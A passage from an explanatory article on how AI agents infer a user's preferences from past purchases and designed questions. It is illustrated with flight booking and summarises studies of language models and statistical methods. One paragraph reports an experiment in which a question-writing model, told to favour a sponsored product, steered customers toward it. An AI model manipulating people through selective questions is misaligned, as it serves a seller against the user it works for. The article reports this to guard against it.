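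People also make mistakes. Balcan and colleagues allow for this by requiring the agent only to get its error rate down to *η* + *ε*, where *η* is the share of purchases that the best weighted sum mispredicts. The logit model gives a better idea of how many more choices the agent needs when people make mistakes. Suppose the agent knows that the traveller values an hour at either $25 or $45, thinks the two equally likely, and watches them respond to a series of offers to save 2 hours for $70. With the $20 noise level used earlier, a traveller with the higher value accepts 73% of these offers and one with the lower value accepts 27%. The agent needs about six choices on average to become 95% sure which value is right. If the noise level is $100, the acceptance rates are 55% and 45%, and the agent needs about 136 choices.

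### Investors with known preferences

These results describe the best that an agent could do with a record. Kim and colleagues measured what language models actually do with one, using their simulated investors, who split a budget between two assets that are equally likely to pay out. Each investor has a utility function of the form

$$U = \frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\text{high}}) + \frac{1+\beta}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\text{low}}), \qquad u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho}$$

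where *x*₍high₎ and *x*₍low₎ are the larger and smaller of the two possible payouts. The parameter *ρ* is risk aversion, which makes extra money matter less to someone who already has more. The parameter *β* is disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome. At *β* = 0 the two outcomes count equally, as expected utility theory requires, and an investor with a negative *β* gives extra weight to the better one.

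An agent that knew this formula would hardly need any data. The investors never make mistakes, and whenever one buys unequal amounts of the two assets, the purchase satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{dear}}}{p_{\text{cheap}}} = \ln(1+\beta) + \rho\,\ln\frac{x_{\text{cheap}}}{x_{\text{dear}}}$$

with *p* for the prices and *x* for the amounts bought. Two such purchases at different relative prices give two equations in two unknowns, which is enough to solve for both parameters exactly.

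Kim and colleagues gave the language models histories of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 past choices from investors across a grid of *β* and *ρ*, but not the formula. They generated 30 sets of recommendations for each case. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. With no history, it recommended whatever maximised the expected return. With one choice, it sometimes copied the pattern too closely and put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset over a wide range of prices. That is bad advice for anyone who prefers more money to less, because the cheaper asset is just as likely to pay.

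Five past choices improved GPT-5's recommendations a lot. For an investor near the median of an earlier experiment with human subjects (*β* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.45), its recommended splits were then less than 5% away from the best ones on average. Using 125 choices gave no better results than using five, both for this investor and over most of the grid. The main exception was investors who gave extreme weight to the better outcome.

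Kim and colleagues also estimated which *β* and *ρ* best explain GPT-5's recommendations. For the near-median investor, the estimates of risk aversion moved towards the true value as the history grew, but those of disappointment aversion stayed around zero, even after 125 choices. GPT-5 seems to have treated the investor as an expected utility maximiser, despite evidence to the contrary.

How much this matters depends on the investor. When one asset costs twice as much as the other, the near-median investor buys 3.8 units of the cheap one for each unit of the expensive one. Without disappointment aversion, they would buy 4.7. An investor with the same risk aversion and a *β* of 0.9 would buy only 1.1, so an agent that assumed *β* = 0 would give them a far riskier portfolio than they want. (GPT-5 did learn something about *β* at this extreme.)

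Claude learned both parameters over most of the grid, while Gemini improved mainly for investors with high disappointment aversion. These were the newest versions available when the researchers collected data for their paper, dated April 2026. Three standard machine-learning methods (nearest neighbours, random forests and support vector regression) also kept improving between 5 and 125 choices. For most investors, support vector regression's welfare loss after 125 choices was less than 5% of its loss after five. The longer histories therefore contained useful information that GPT-5 did not use.

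This doesn't make the simpler methods better in general, because the comparison is between each method's errors at 125 choices and its own errors at five, and a method that starts badly has more room to improve. The task also suits the simpler methods. An investor's best split depends only on the relative price of the two assets, so a list of 125 error-free purchases nearly always includes one made at a similar price, and copying it works well. A new flight that differs from the old ones in eight ways is unlikely to have such a close match.

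### Five rounds of flight choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights varied in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each attribute, a user had one of five preferences, ranging from strongly preferring less of it to strongly preferring more. This gave 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preference on any attribute. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

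They compared the language models with a Bayesian model that began by treating all 624 users as equally likely. It ruled out every user who would have chosen differently, averaged the weights of those who remained, and recommended the flight that scored best under the averaged weights.

| Assistant | Correct after one choice | Correct after five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | 40% | 42% |
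| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian model | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first choice. Giving them 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference, so a shortage of data wasn't the main problem. Asking them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference either. Some had inferred more about the user's preferences than they used when choosing a flight. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate those preferences and then calculated the best flight from its answers, accuracy rose from 51% to 57%.

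Even the Bayesian model couldn't have identified every user from five choices. A choice among three flights has three possible outcomes, so five choices can distinguish at most 3⁵ = 243 kinds of user. Of the 624 users, 80 make the same choices as another user because their weights differ only in scale. Telling the other 544 apart takes at least six choices, even with perfectly designed menus. With eight attributes instead of four, there would be over 380,000 distinguishable users, but the minimum would only rise to 12. The number of choices needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, much as in Balcan and colleagues' formula, even though the number of possible preferences grows exponentially.

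Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 sample conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian model would have, including that model's many wrong guesses in the early rounds. After five choices, Gemma was right 61% of the time if trained on the correct answers and 76% if trained on the Bayesian model's. The other two models showed the same pattern.

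Language models learn better from the Bayesian model's answers, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to observe, so training on it rewards a lucky guess. The Bayesian model's answer is the best guess from the evidence so far, and a language model can learn to make the same guess. Training on flights also helped with hotels and with real products in a simulated shop, so the models had learned something about updating as well as about flights. However, the sample conversations covered all 624 users, and a deployed agent would meet people whose preferences its training hadn't included.

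*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of the same models to see what the training had changed. The version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian model's answers agreed with that model's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers used simple statistical tools to extract each version's inferences about the user from its activations, then calculated the best recommendation from those inferences. The calculated recommendations agreed with the Bayesian model's 86% of the time for the Bayesian-trained version, hardly more than its own 84%, and 78% of the time for the other. The Bayesian-trained version therefore made nearly full use of what it had inferred. To get more out of five choices, it would need to draw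 better inferences from them.

All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the early plateau may not apply to newer ones. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate a probability from a table of past cases and then make a decision. With reasoning on, all three made no errors when the cases had at most one feature. Claude and Gemini made some errors with five features, mostly because their probability estimates were inaccurate. The task didn't involve anyone's preferences, but it required the same kind of inference, and it again got harder as the number of features rose.

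Qiu and colleagues' simulated users were as likely to want long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones, so general knowledge about travellers didn't help predict their choices. With 500 human users, the untrained models did well after a single choice, though they still didn't improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the early success to people's predictable preferences, such as a liking for cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a common shortcut among models without the training, which is to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. This works well on average but fails for people who would pay more to avoid a layover.

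The Bayesian model and the language models trained to imitate it did worse with humans than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had reported. With humans, the Bayesian model also did worse than the language models. It ruled out a preference after a single contrary choice, so one mistake by the user could permanently eliminate the right one. A logit model would only have made that preference less likely.

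### Starting from other people's choices

An agent that begins with a good prior needs fewer choices from the principal. Arcanjo and colleagues compared their language model's prior with one fitted to other people's choices, testing both on 100 people from each of seven datasets. The table gives the match rate at cold start, when the agent has details such as the person's age and income but has seen none of their choices. The last column gives the number of other people a company would have to survey before a model fitted to their choices became more accurate than the language model's prior.

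| Choices | Uninformative prior | Language model's prior | Prior from other people | Survey size that beats the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 70% | About 6 |
| London trips | 22% | 62% | 78% | Under 6 |
| Cars, US | 34% | 52% | 64% | Under 2 |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 50% | About 3 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 49% | 54% | 66% | Under 3 |
| Beer, US | 35% | 48% | 54% | About 65 |
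| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 75% | About 4 |

By match rate, the language model's guess replaces very little survey data, except on beer. The more favourable figure of 6 to 40 people comes from log-loss, which scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the option the person took and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model fitted to a handful of people makes many confident mistakes, so it needs a larger survey to beat the language model on log-loss. The language model can also be overconfident. On Chinese car buyers, its prior raised the match rate by 7 points but had a worse log-loss than using no information.

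Most of the benefit came from knowing the task. When the researchers left out the personal details and asked about a typical person, such as a typical Swiss traveller, the prior improved log-loss about as much as it did with them on five of the seven datasets, all except Swiss travel and beer.

The advantage in match rate disappeared after one observed choice on the London trips, electric cars and beer. But on Swiss travel, US cars and credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the last step that everyone in the dataset reached. These people made between 6 and 17 choices each, and the researchers kept three back for testing, so the results cover the first dozen or so choices at most.

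Data on other people can also show how preferences vary together. If travellers who dislike changing trains also tend to dislike long journeys, the agent can learn about both weights from a choice that involves only one. In the language model's prior, every weight was unrelated to the rest. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the model's guesses but took the pattern of variation from the population data, the agent learned faster on every dataset except Swiss travel. On four of them, it ended within about a point of the prior based entirely on other people.

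A service can also build this kind of prior while it runs. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, simulated a tutoring chatbot that started with no data. For each of 24 questions, it showed each student two answers in different teaching styles. After every session, it updated its estimate of what students in general prefer and started the next session from that estimate. Over hundreds of students, it eliminated 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from picking styles at random, a little over half of what a simple rule fitted to each student in hindsight could achieve. Language models played the students, so real students may have more or less in common with each other.

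### Whether a language model can replace the fitted model

Arcanjo and colleagues also tested a language model with the observed choices in its prompt instead. On four of the seven datasets, it fell further behind their Bayesian method as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the other three, it started lower but improved about as fast.

Their small model ran without reasoning, unlike the frontier model that matched a fitted model on Ellis and Huang's lotteries. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made serious decision errors on even their easiest problems without reasoning, but none on those problems with a medium amount of reasoning. Switching reasoning off could explain much of the 17-point gap, although reasoning instructions did not help the older models that Qiu and colleagues tested.

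A frontier model with reasoning on might also match the fitted model on the car surveys, or it might do worse because the surveys have many more attributes than a pair of lotteries. Running one on Arcanjo and colleagues' seven datasets would be an easy way to find out.

For now, the fitted model is the safer default when a task has many attributes and the operator has data on other customers, because it uses that data explicitly. When there are few choices from the principal and no other data, a language model's general knowledge is useful, either as a prior or as the predictor itself. That knowledge probably also helps explain why two lottery choices did about as well as a written prompt, since Claude was already right 65% of the time before it saw the choices or the prompt.

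### When a record is long enough

How many past choices an agent needs depends on the decision, so a fixed threshold, such as 40 bookings, would be a poor rule for when it may act. In the earlier example, the agent had two of the traveller's bookings and a table of five possible hourly values. If a new flight saves 2 hours for $30, buying it is a mistake only if the traveller values an hour at $10. That has a probability of about 6% in the table, and the mistake would cost $10, so the expected loss from buying is about 55 cents, which is small enough for the agent to go ahead.

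If the flight costs $70 more, the expected loss is about $10 from buying and $11 from declining. Two bookings aren't enough to make this decision well, but the stakes are small and a traveller might accept the risk to avoid being bothered. They would probably be less willing to let an agent invest their pension with the same uncertainty about their preferences, because a mistake could cost thousands of dollars.

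Some tasks also supply choices faster than others. A household that buys 30 items a week makes over 1,500 grocery choices a year, though many are repeats that reveal little. Someone who flies four times a year would need a decade to make 40 bookings, and by then their preferences may have changed because they had children, changed jobs or developed a bad back. An AI agent that books travel will usually have to rely on its prior, or ask questions, for as long as the person uses it.

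It can also be hard to tell whether more choices would help. An agent whose accuracy has stopped rising may have learned all there is to learn from the record, or it may have stopped learning too soon, as GPT-5 did with disappointment aversion. Kim and colleagues suggest fitting a simple model to the same choices as a check. If that model keeps improving as choices are added, the agent needs a better method before more data.

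## Which choices to record and which questions to ask

The traveller paid $80 to save 4 hours and refused to pay $150 to save 3, which puts the value of an hour between $20 and $50. The agent could learn this only because of the prices on offer. If both faster flights had cost $500 more, the traveller would almost certainly have refused both, and the agent would have learned little. An agent that asks questions can set the prices itself, while one working from a purchase record is limited to the prices the traveller happened to face.

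### How much an answer can teach

Statisticians use bits to measure how much information an answer gives. An answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities gives 1 bit. Suppose an hour is equally likely to be worth anything from $20 to $50 to the traveller, and they answer without error. Asking whether they would pay $35 to save an hour gives 1 bit, because either answer halves the range.

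A question at $25 yields less. Five times out of six the traveller says yes, which rules out only the values below $25 and gives 0.26 bits. One time in six they say no, which leaves only $20 to $25 and gives 2.58 bits. The average is about 0.65 bits. A question at $100 yields nothing, because the agent already knows the answer. (Easy lottery pairs taught Claude little about Ellis and Huang's subjects for much the same reason.)

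People also make mistakes, and a formula that the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956 takes them into account. The expected information from a question *q* is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_v\left[H(y \mid v)\right]$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, *y* is the answer and *v* is the value of an hour. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew *v*, which is zero for a person who never errs. The table applies the formula to five questions, first without errors, then with a traveller who gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and finally with the logit model and its $20 noise level.

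| Would you pay... | No errors | Wrong one time in ten | Logit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 to save 1 hour? | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| $140 to save 4 hours? | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| $25 to save 1 hour? | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| $100 to save 4 hours? | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| $100 to save 1 hour? | 0 | 0 | Under 0.01 |

The questions that would be most informative if people made no errors are those where they are close to indifferent, but under the logit model, that is also where they err most. At $35 for one hour, a wrong answer costs the traveller at most $15, which is less than the $20 noise level, so their answers are little better than coin flips. Asking about 4 hours at the same hourly rate raises the stakes fourfold and the information tenfold. This assumes that the noise stays at $20 as the sums grow and that a fourth hour is worth as much as the first, and either assumption could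 be wrong.

### When information doesn't help

An agent can learn a lot about someone without making a better decision for them. Suppose again that the traveller answers without error, and the agent is considering a flight that saves 2 hours for $50. Two hours are worth $70 to the traveller on average, so the agent plans to buy. Asking whether an hour is worth more than $35 would yield a full bit of information, but it can't change the plan, because even after a "no", 2 hours are worth $55 on average. Asking the same question at $25 yields less information but is worth more. If the traveller says no, 2 hours are worth only $45 on average, and the agent saves $5 by not buying. This happens one time in six, so asking is worth about 83 cents.

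For a flight that saves 2 hours for $70, the ranking reverses. The $35 question is then worth $7.50, because the flight costs $35 per hour saved and the answer effectively decides whether to book it. But an agent that asks such questions before every booking doesn't save the traveller much work, so it makes sense to favour questions whose answers will also improve later decisions.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a compromise between the two ways of scoring. Its system picks survey questions by how much they should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions, and ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect those answers. It can also stop earlier for people whose answers have revealed more. For the traveller, the target questions could be about the flights they are likely to see this year.

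### Choosing the next question

Adaptive questioning repeats the same few steps:

1. Hold a belief, meaning a set of possible preferences with a probability for each.
2. Write several candidate questions, and work out how likely each answer would be under each possible preference.
3. Score the questions by expected information, or by expected improvement in the decision, and ask the best one.
4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule, and stop when the best remaining question isn't worth the interruption.

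Market researchers and decision theorists used versions of preference elicitation long before language models. Belinda Li and colleagues brought language models into it in 2023, and in 2024 Kunal Handa and colleagues combined language models with the Bayesian method of choosing questions.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the scoring step matters. The method was tested mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which a model has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o identified 45% of celebrities when simply told to ask informative questions, 50% when it judged for itself which candidate question was most informative, and 86% when a program scored its candidate questions with Lindley's formula.

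Scoring questions only by the uncertainty of their answers gave 64%. This method favours questions such as whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict, but almost as hard for someone who knows who the celebrity is, so it does little to identify them. The same risk arises with preferences. Choudhury and colleagues also had models ask 200 simulated users five questions each and then recommend films. The full formula produced better-rated recommendations than prompting alone, while scoring by uncertainty gave no improvement.

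Scoring every candidate question at run time is slow, and the score usually covers only the next question, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only with a follow-up. In the $50 flight example, the $35 question can't change the decision alone, but a "no" followed by another "no" at $27.50 would. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to ask good questions without the scoring step. This cut the computation needed at run time more than 25-fold and more than doubled a small model's success rate at 20 Questions. They didn't test the method on preferences.

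*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for asking users about their preferences, although these concerned how a chatbot should explain things. Each simulated user cared about two to four qualities, such as humour or formal definitions, and the system could ask about five of 15. It had learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, and it used this to predict the user's profile. A language model then wrote an answer to fit that profile. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, the method averaged 80.8 across four subject areas, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

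The comparison overstates the benefit of adaptive questioning. Assuming everyone had the average user's preferences, without asking any questions, scored 72 to 82 depending on the subject, or about 75 on average. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and five random questions closed 21%, so choosing questions well saved about one question. Without the learned correlations, the system stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked, so most of the benefit came from what it had learned about other people. Careful selection may matter more for prices, where a badly chosen question can yield no information, but Bose and colleagues didn't test that.

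Language models without such help can ask bad questions. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of frontier models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to responses that fit the user worse than a generic one. A question such as "Do you prefer short flights?" has an obvious answer and doesn't mention price. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, each question offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each. The researchers also screened the questions for whether the answers could affect the decision.

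A company that earns money from a sale may choose questions that steer the customer toward it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated customers choosing between two products, each with its own strength. In one version, the model writing the question was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The customer answered honestly, and a separate model that knew nothing about the sponsorship made the recommendation. It picked the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% with a neutral question. The biased question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. Telling the question writer only that the platform would benefit changed nothing. The test was small and the customers' preferences were invented, so it shows only that such manipulation is possible. A principal could guard against it by checking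 that the questions cover every attribute on which the options differ much.

### What a log has to contain

Recording purchases takes no extra time from the principal, but an incomplete record can mislead the agent. The log needs to include the flights the traveller rejected as well as the one they bought, because the $20 limit depends on the slower flight.

The log also has to record what the traveller saw. If a flight that would have saved 3 hours for $150 was on the third page of results and they never got that far, they didn't refuse it, so we can't infer that they value an hour at less than $50. When someone fills in the options afterwards, the log can include ones the traveller never considered. The London menus that Arcanjo and colleagues used, for example, may include a bus that the traveller didn't know about. Leaving without buying is also a choice, and Arcanjo and colleagues listed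 it as an option in their beer survey.

Prices should include everything the person expected to pay. If a bag cost $40 on the slower flight and nothing on the faster one, and the traveller had a bag, they paid only $40 more to save 4 hours. The lower limit then falls from $20 an hour to $10.

Finally, the log should record who paid and for whom. If an employer paid the extra $80, the booking is weak evidence of what the traveller would spend themselves. A booking for an elderly parent may reflect how much the buyer values the parent's comfort. Arcanjo and colleagues' prompt for Swiss travellers included whether the traveller was paying their own fare, but an ordinary order history may not include this. The log should also mark any purchase the agent chose.

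### Attributes that always move together

Even a complete log of choices can't show how much a person values each of two attributes that always change together. Suppose each stop on the traveller's usual routes adds exactly 2 hours, and they have paid $60 to avoid one stop but refused to pay $90. Avoiding a stop and saving 2 hours are together worth between $60 and $90 to them, but their choices don't show how much of that is for the time and how much is for the stop.

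| What the traveller values | 2 hours and 1 stop less | 4 hours and 2 stops less | 2 hours less, same stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 an hour, stops don't matter | $70 | $140 | $70 |
| $20 an hour, $30 a stop | $70 | $140 | $40 |
| Time doesn't matter, $70 a stop | $70 | $140 | $0 |

All three travellers would make the same choices on the old routes, so a thousand more bookings there wouldn't help the agent tell them apart. The agent would learn more by asking one question about a new flight that costs $50 more and saves 2 hours without removing a stop, because only the traveller in the top row should take it.

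Attributes that usually move together cause a milder version of the same problem. A choice shows how someone trades two attributes off only if each option is better on one of them. If the differences between options follow a normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, the share of such choices is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 50% when the attributes are unrelated, but only 14% at a correlation of 0.9.

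Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how accuracy changes when two qualities are correlated in the training data. They used chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and chose the better answer in each pair with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They trained models on 15,000 comparisons, then tested them on new pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a test on such pairs would barely have revealed the problem.

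### When the situation affects both the menu and the choice

On work trips, the traveller mostly looks at fast, expensive flights and cares a lot about time. On holidays, they look at cheap flights and don't mind waiting. The purpose of the trip affects both which flights they look at and how much they value time, which makes it a confounder. An agent that doesn't know the purpose might conclude from the work trips that the traveller values an hour at $60, and then book an expensive flight for a family holiday.

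Recording the purpose is necessary but may not be enough. If the traveller has never considered a fast flight for a holiday, the log contains no evidence of what they would pay for one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this gap using a dataset of chatbot conversations in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Each group wrote its own prompts, so the helpfulness group mostly judged answers to ordinary requests and the harmlessness group judged answers to provocative ones.

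The researchers used an expanded version with synthetic judgments for the missing combinations, such as how helpful an answer to a provocative prompt is. This let them vary how often the type of prompt matched the aim of the person judging it. They trained their models on 30,000 comparisons and always told them the person's aim. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

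| Training pairs where prompt and aim matched | Simple model, matched pairs | Simple model, mismatched pairs | Adjusted model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The adjusted model's training discouraged it from using information about the type of prompt. This helped when some of the training pairs were mismatched, but when none were, both models did only slightly better than guessing on mismatched pairs. Making 10% of the training pairs mismatched raised the adjusted model's accuracy on such pairs by 5.4 points, about half the improvement from a fully balanced set. The experiment pooled many people's judgments of text, so the exact figures won't apply to one person's flights. But it suggests that the traveller's agent should ask a few questions about fast flights for holidays, which are missing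 from the log.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend varying one attribute at a time and asking people to explain their choices. Explanations could reveal a confounder that nobody thought to record, but they may be inaccurate. The professionals in Lai and colleagues' email study gave urgency as a reason far more often than their choices supported.

### Real purchases or designed questions

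The main advantage of a purchase is that the person gave up money for it. The traveller can answer a hypothetical question without spending anything, so they may say they would pay $140 to save 4 hours and then decide not to at the checkout. But the questioner can set the prices, vary travel time separately from the number of stops, and ask about holidays as well as work trips.

If unpaid answers are merely noisier than purchases, good questions can make up for the noise. Suppose the noise level is $40 for hypothetical questions and $20 for purchases, and an hour is again worth between $20 and $50. Asking whether the traveller would pay $140 to save 4 hours then yields about 0.12 bits of information. Observing a real choice about whether to pay $60 for the same saving yields about 0.06 bits, because the traveller would nearly always accept.

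Bias is harder to correct. If the traveller overstates the value of an hour by $10 whenever no money is at stake, more questions will only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure. Purchases can reveal this bias, so it makes sense to learn the trade-offs between attributes mainly from questions and check the overall willingness to pay against the log. When the traveller's answers and purchases conflict about money, the agent should generally trust a purchase they made for themselves with their own card, provided the log shows what else was on offer.

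An agent can also get both advantages by asking about a purchase the traveller is about to make. It could show them two available flights whose price difference makes the choice informative, then book the one they pick. But airlines won't always offer a flight at the most informative price, and few people fly often enough for such questions to replace hypothetical ones.

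## How similar the new task must be to the old ones

The traveller's two bookings were for trips they took alone and paid for themselves. The agent will eventually face a trip that differs from these, and it can differ in three ways.

The mildest difference between a new task and the old ones is a new value of a familiar attribute. The two bookings involved savings of 3 and 4 hours. Suppose the agent now finds a flight to Sydney that costs $250 more and saves 9 hours. If every hour is worth $35 to the traveller, the saving is worth $315 and the agent should buy the flight. But the bookings fit equally well with the assumption that each hour after the fourth is worth only half as much, in which case the saving is worth $227.50 and the agent shouldn't buy it.

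A trip with a small child introduces attributes that played no part in the traveller's past choices, such as whether the airline provides a cot, lets parents take a pushchair to the gate or seats families together. The record contains no evidence of how much the traveller values these, so the agent's estimate comes entirely from its prior, and more solo bookings wouldn't change that.

When an employer pays, the flights, attributes and prices may all be the same as before, but the traveller's preferences between them aren't. In the logit model, the value of an hour is the weight on time divided by the weight on price:

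$$v = \frac{w_{\text{time}}}{w_{\text{price}}}$$

Suppose the traveller dislikes a wasted hour as much as ever but cares half as much about the employer's money as about their own. The value of an hour then doubles from $35 to $70. Only the weight on price has changed, so an agent that knows who is paying can keep what it learned about, say, trading hours against stops. (It should also ask whether the employer has a travel policy, which no record of holidays would reveal.)

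Bringing the child also changes the traveler's preferences. Four hours in an airport may be tolerable with a book but not with a toddler. An agent can spot new values and new attributes by comparing the menu with its log, but it can't spot a change in preferences that way. To notice one, it has to know what the trip is for, who is going and who is paying.

### How far people's own preferences carry over

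If people's attitudes changed completely from one area of life to another, no agent could use their choices in one to predict their choices in the other. Economists who study whether attitudes carry over have mostly looked at risk. In the standard theory, each person has a single attitude to financial risk that applies everywhere, but many psychologists doubt that people have such an attitude.

*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. In 2004 the employees chose their health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance. They also decided how much of their contributions to an employer-run retirement account, the 401(k), to put in low-risk funds. Alcoa had just introduced new benefits, so most of these were fresh decisions. The researchers knew which options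 each employee was offered and at what prices, and could rank the options in each area from riskiest to safest.

Employees who took more risk than their colleagues with one kind of insurance tended to do so with the others. For any given insurance choice, an employee's other insurance choices had about four times the predictive power of detailed demographic data. The retirement decision was much less closely related to the insurance choices, although the link was stronger among employees who were older, better paid or apparently more financially sophisticated.

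In a second analysis, Einav and colleagues calculated how many employees made six choices that a single degree of risk aversion could explain. Just over 30% did, even though the model allowed risk aversion to shift between areas, as long as it shifted equally for everyone. This figure could overstate or understate how many employees had a consistent attitude to risk. In each of the five kinds of insurance, more than half of employees took the safest option, so about 11% would have taken the safest option in all five even if their choices had been unrelated. Some of the rest may have had a consistent attitude to risk but known something about their own health that the model missed.

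Employees' caution also varied widely across the six decisions. Depending on the type of insurance, 52% to 70% of them bought the safest version, but only 17% put all their retirement contributions in the low-risk funds, and 41% put none there. An agent that inferred "avoids risk" from the insurance choices and invested accordingly would have invested differently from most of these employees.

Prices explain some of this. The safest health plan cost on average $325 a year more than the next safest, and for a typical employee it would have paid out about $351 more. Someone with no dislike of risk could have bought it just because the extra payout exceeded the extra price. So choosing the safest option isn't equally good evidence of risk aversion in every setting, and the agent needs the prices to interpret each choice.

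### Carrying over a rank instead of an amount

Einav and colleagues' main result concerns where people stand relative to others. An agent can use that kind of consistency if it also has data on how other people behave in the new situation. Let *μ* be the average value of an hour among travellers, *σ* its standard deviation, and *r* the correlation between people's values in the old situation and the new one. The best straight-line prediction is

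$$\hat v_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(v_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

In a made-up example, travellers value an hour at $35 on average when they pay for themselves, with a standard deviation of $15, and at $70 when an employer pays, with a standard deviation of $30. A traveller who values an hour at $50 on their own trips is one standard deviation above average. If *r* is 0.5, the agent should predict $85 for a work trip. Reusing the $50 would put a traveller who values time more than average below the average for work trips.

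Assuming that this traveller will be just as unusual on work trips gives an estimate of $100. The table compares the typical errors from making this assumption, ignoring the record, and using the formula. All three methods are given the averages, the standard deviations, and the traveller's value on their own trips.

| Correlation between old and new | Ignore the record | Assume the same rank | Use the formula |
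|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $42 | $30 |
| 0.25 | $30 | $37 | $29 |
| 0.5 | $30 | $30 | $26 |
| 0.75 | $30 | $21 | $20 |
| 1 | $30 | $0 | $0 |

Ignoring the record produces the same error at every correlation, and assuming the same rank does better only when the correlation is above 0.5. The formula is never worse than either approach, but at a correlation of 0.5 it cuts the error only from $30 to $26. A moderately strong link between two situations therefore helps the agent less than one might expect. A company would also have to estimate the correlation from customers who had made choices in both situations.

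### Why the size of the stakes matters

Testing whether the amount of risk aversion stays the same is harder than testing whether the rank does. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested this using three deductible choices that households made in their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays before the insurer pays anything.

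A household's choice of deductible can reveal how risk averse it is. Suppose a household pays $40 a year to lower its deductible from $500 to $250, and has a 10% chance of making one claim. The lower deductible saves it $25 on average, so it is paying $15 to reduce its risk. Barseghyan and colleagues compared households' choices of home and car insurance, using a separate claim rate for each household and each kind of cover. They assumed that households maximised expected utility using the true rates. They rejected the hypothesis that risk aversion was stable across the two kinds of cover. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than their cars, and the result held under several alternative assumptions.

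The result still depends on the model used to infer risk aversion from choices. A household that overestimates its chance of a burst pipe will look more risk averse when it chooses home insurance, even if its attitude to risk is the same everywhere. Einav and colleagues argue that any test for complete consistency has this problem, because it also tests the assumptions used to measure risk aversion.

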